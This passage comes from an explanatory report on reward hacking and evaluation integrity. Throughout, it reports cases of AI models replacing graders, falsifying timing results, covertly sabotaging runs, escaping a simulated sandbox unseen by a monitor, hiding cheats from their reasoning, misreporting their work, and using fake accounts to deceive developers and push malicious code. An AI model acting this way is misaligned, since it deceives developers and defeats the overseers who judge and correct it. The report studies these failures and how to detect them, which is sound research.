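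"Loss of evidence" seems the better description, partly because it suggests the right fix, which is to stop penalising the reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not deliberately penalise reasoning. Protecting the log would not have helped, because the reasoning it recorded no longer mentioned the shortcut. A more accurate judge could even have made things worse, since penalising subtler admissions would have discouraged those too.

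In small training experiments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising mentions of a cheat in a model's final answer also removed them from its reasoning, so exempting the reasoning from penalties may not be enough to keep cheats visible there.

Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

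In another AISI test, a model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, while a monitor saw only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These tests measure what models can do when asked, not how often they would do it unprompted.

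### Judges that were themselves at fault

MIRI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that OpenAI found a fault in one of its reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. Nothing in the answers was hidden from the reward model, so a sound judge reading the same text would have scored them differently.

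Other models have tried to influence people. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in fully simulated tests, the model used fake identities to deceive developers and fake accounts to argue against accurate results. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a similar attempt on a real developer during an AISI test. The developers were deciding whether to trust code, not grading the model, but the swap tests still apply. A developer who relied on accurate results would reject the code despite the fake accounts' comments, and a less careful one might reject it if those comments were missing. As with the false note about the database, both the judge and the evidence are at fault.

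### Why the reports do not give a count

The table sorts the main cases by the swap tests.

| Case | Sound judge, same evidence | Same judge, honest evidence | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 replaces the grader | Verdict changes | No change | Judge |
| o3 disables the timing | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Both |
| A model looks up the answer | No change | No change | Evidence incomplete |
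| Gemini 3.1 Pro hides a change to a run | Probably no change | Verdict changes | Evidence |
| Google's penalty removes admissions | No change | Verdict changes | Evidence |
| A reward model favours goblins | Verdict changes | No change | Judge |
| Fake accounts defend bad code | Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Both |

The even spread comes from the choice of examples and doesn't show how common each failure is. The two failures can't be counted from the reports, because evaluators sort cheating by method or by the rule it broke, and a single category can contain both. For example, Hamin and Edelman's "grader gaming" covers both the switched-off checks and the crashed server.

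*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to a count, but it tested small models far behind the frontier. The agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of all runs and never read the held-out test data during training. However, an edit to the evaluation code could change either how it computed the score or how it reported the result, so the figure combines the two failures. The rate was one half for both language models, which would happen if one of the two agent designs always tried to edit the code and the other never did.

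Even a careful count would cover only the cases evaluators caught. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looking for high scores found three cases and a monitoring model found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the two methods worked independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The true number could be higher, because both methods are better at finding blatant cheating.

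Because of this bias, the published cases probably underrepresent successful tampering with evidence. A reviewer can find the edit when a model replaces its grader, but a good forgery produces a believable result that nobody has a reason to check.

Laboratories also choose what to publish about their own models. Google disclosed an embarrassing mistake, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar training runs went unnoticed or unreported. Tests by competitors raise a different problem. For example, Anthropic published the study by Lynch and colleagues, in which a Google model behaved worst. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using the results to rank models. Independent access helps, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models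 at four companies, including Google and Anthropic.

### What a model meant to do

Intent is the hardest thing to establish. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to falsify the timing followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. o3 could evidently identify its plan as unwelcome, yet it gave the scoring program a false timing while describing the trick openly in its transcript, where a person could read it.

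Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, by contrast, contained an explicit plan to "intervene subtly". Even this is uncertain evidence, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test made little visible difference.

Models can also write misleading reports without any visible plan to mislead. *why do models task game*, which mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresented their work after reasoning that contained little more than a note that it was time to summarise. Models that cheated more on agent tasks also invented more answers to impossible questions, which may point to a general habit of producing plausible text. NIST avoids the question of what the model understood by defining cheating by what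 the evaluator intended. That definition is enough to decide whether a score is valid, but not to predict what the model will do when its evaluator changes the test.

Better behaviour is just as hard to interpret. AISI's test involving the real developer covered seven models in 122 runs, for which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safety filters. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or greater awareness of being tested.
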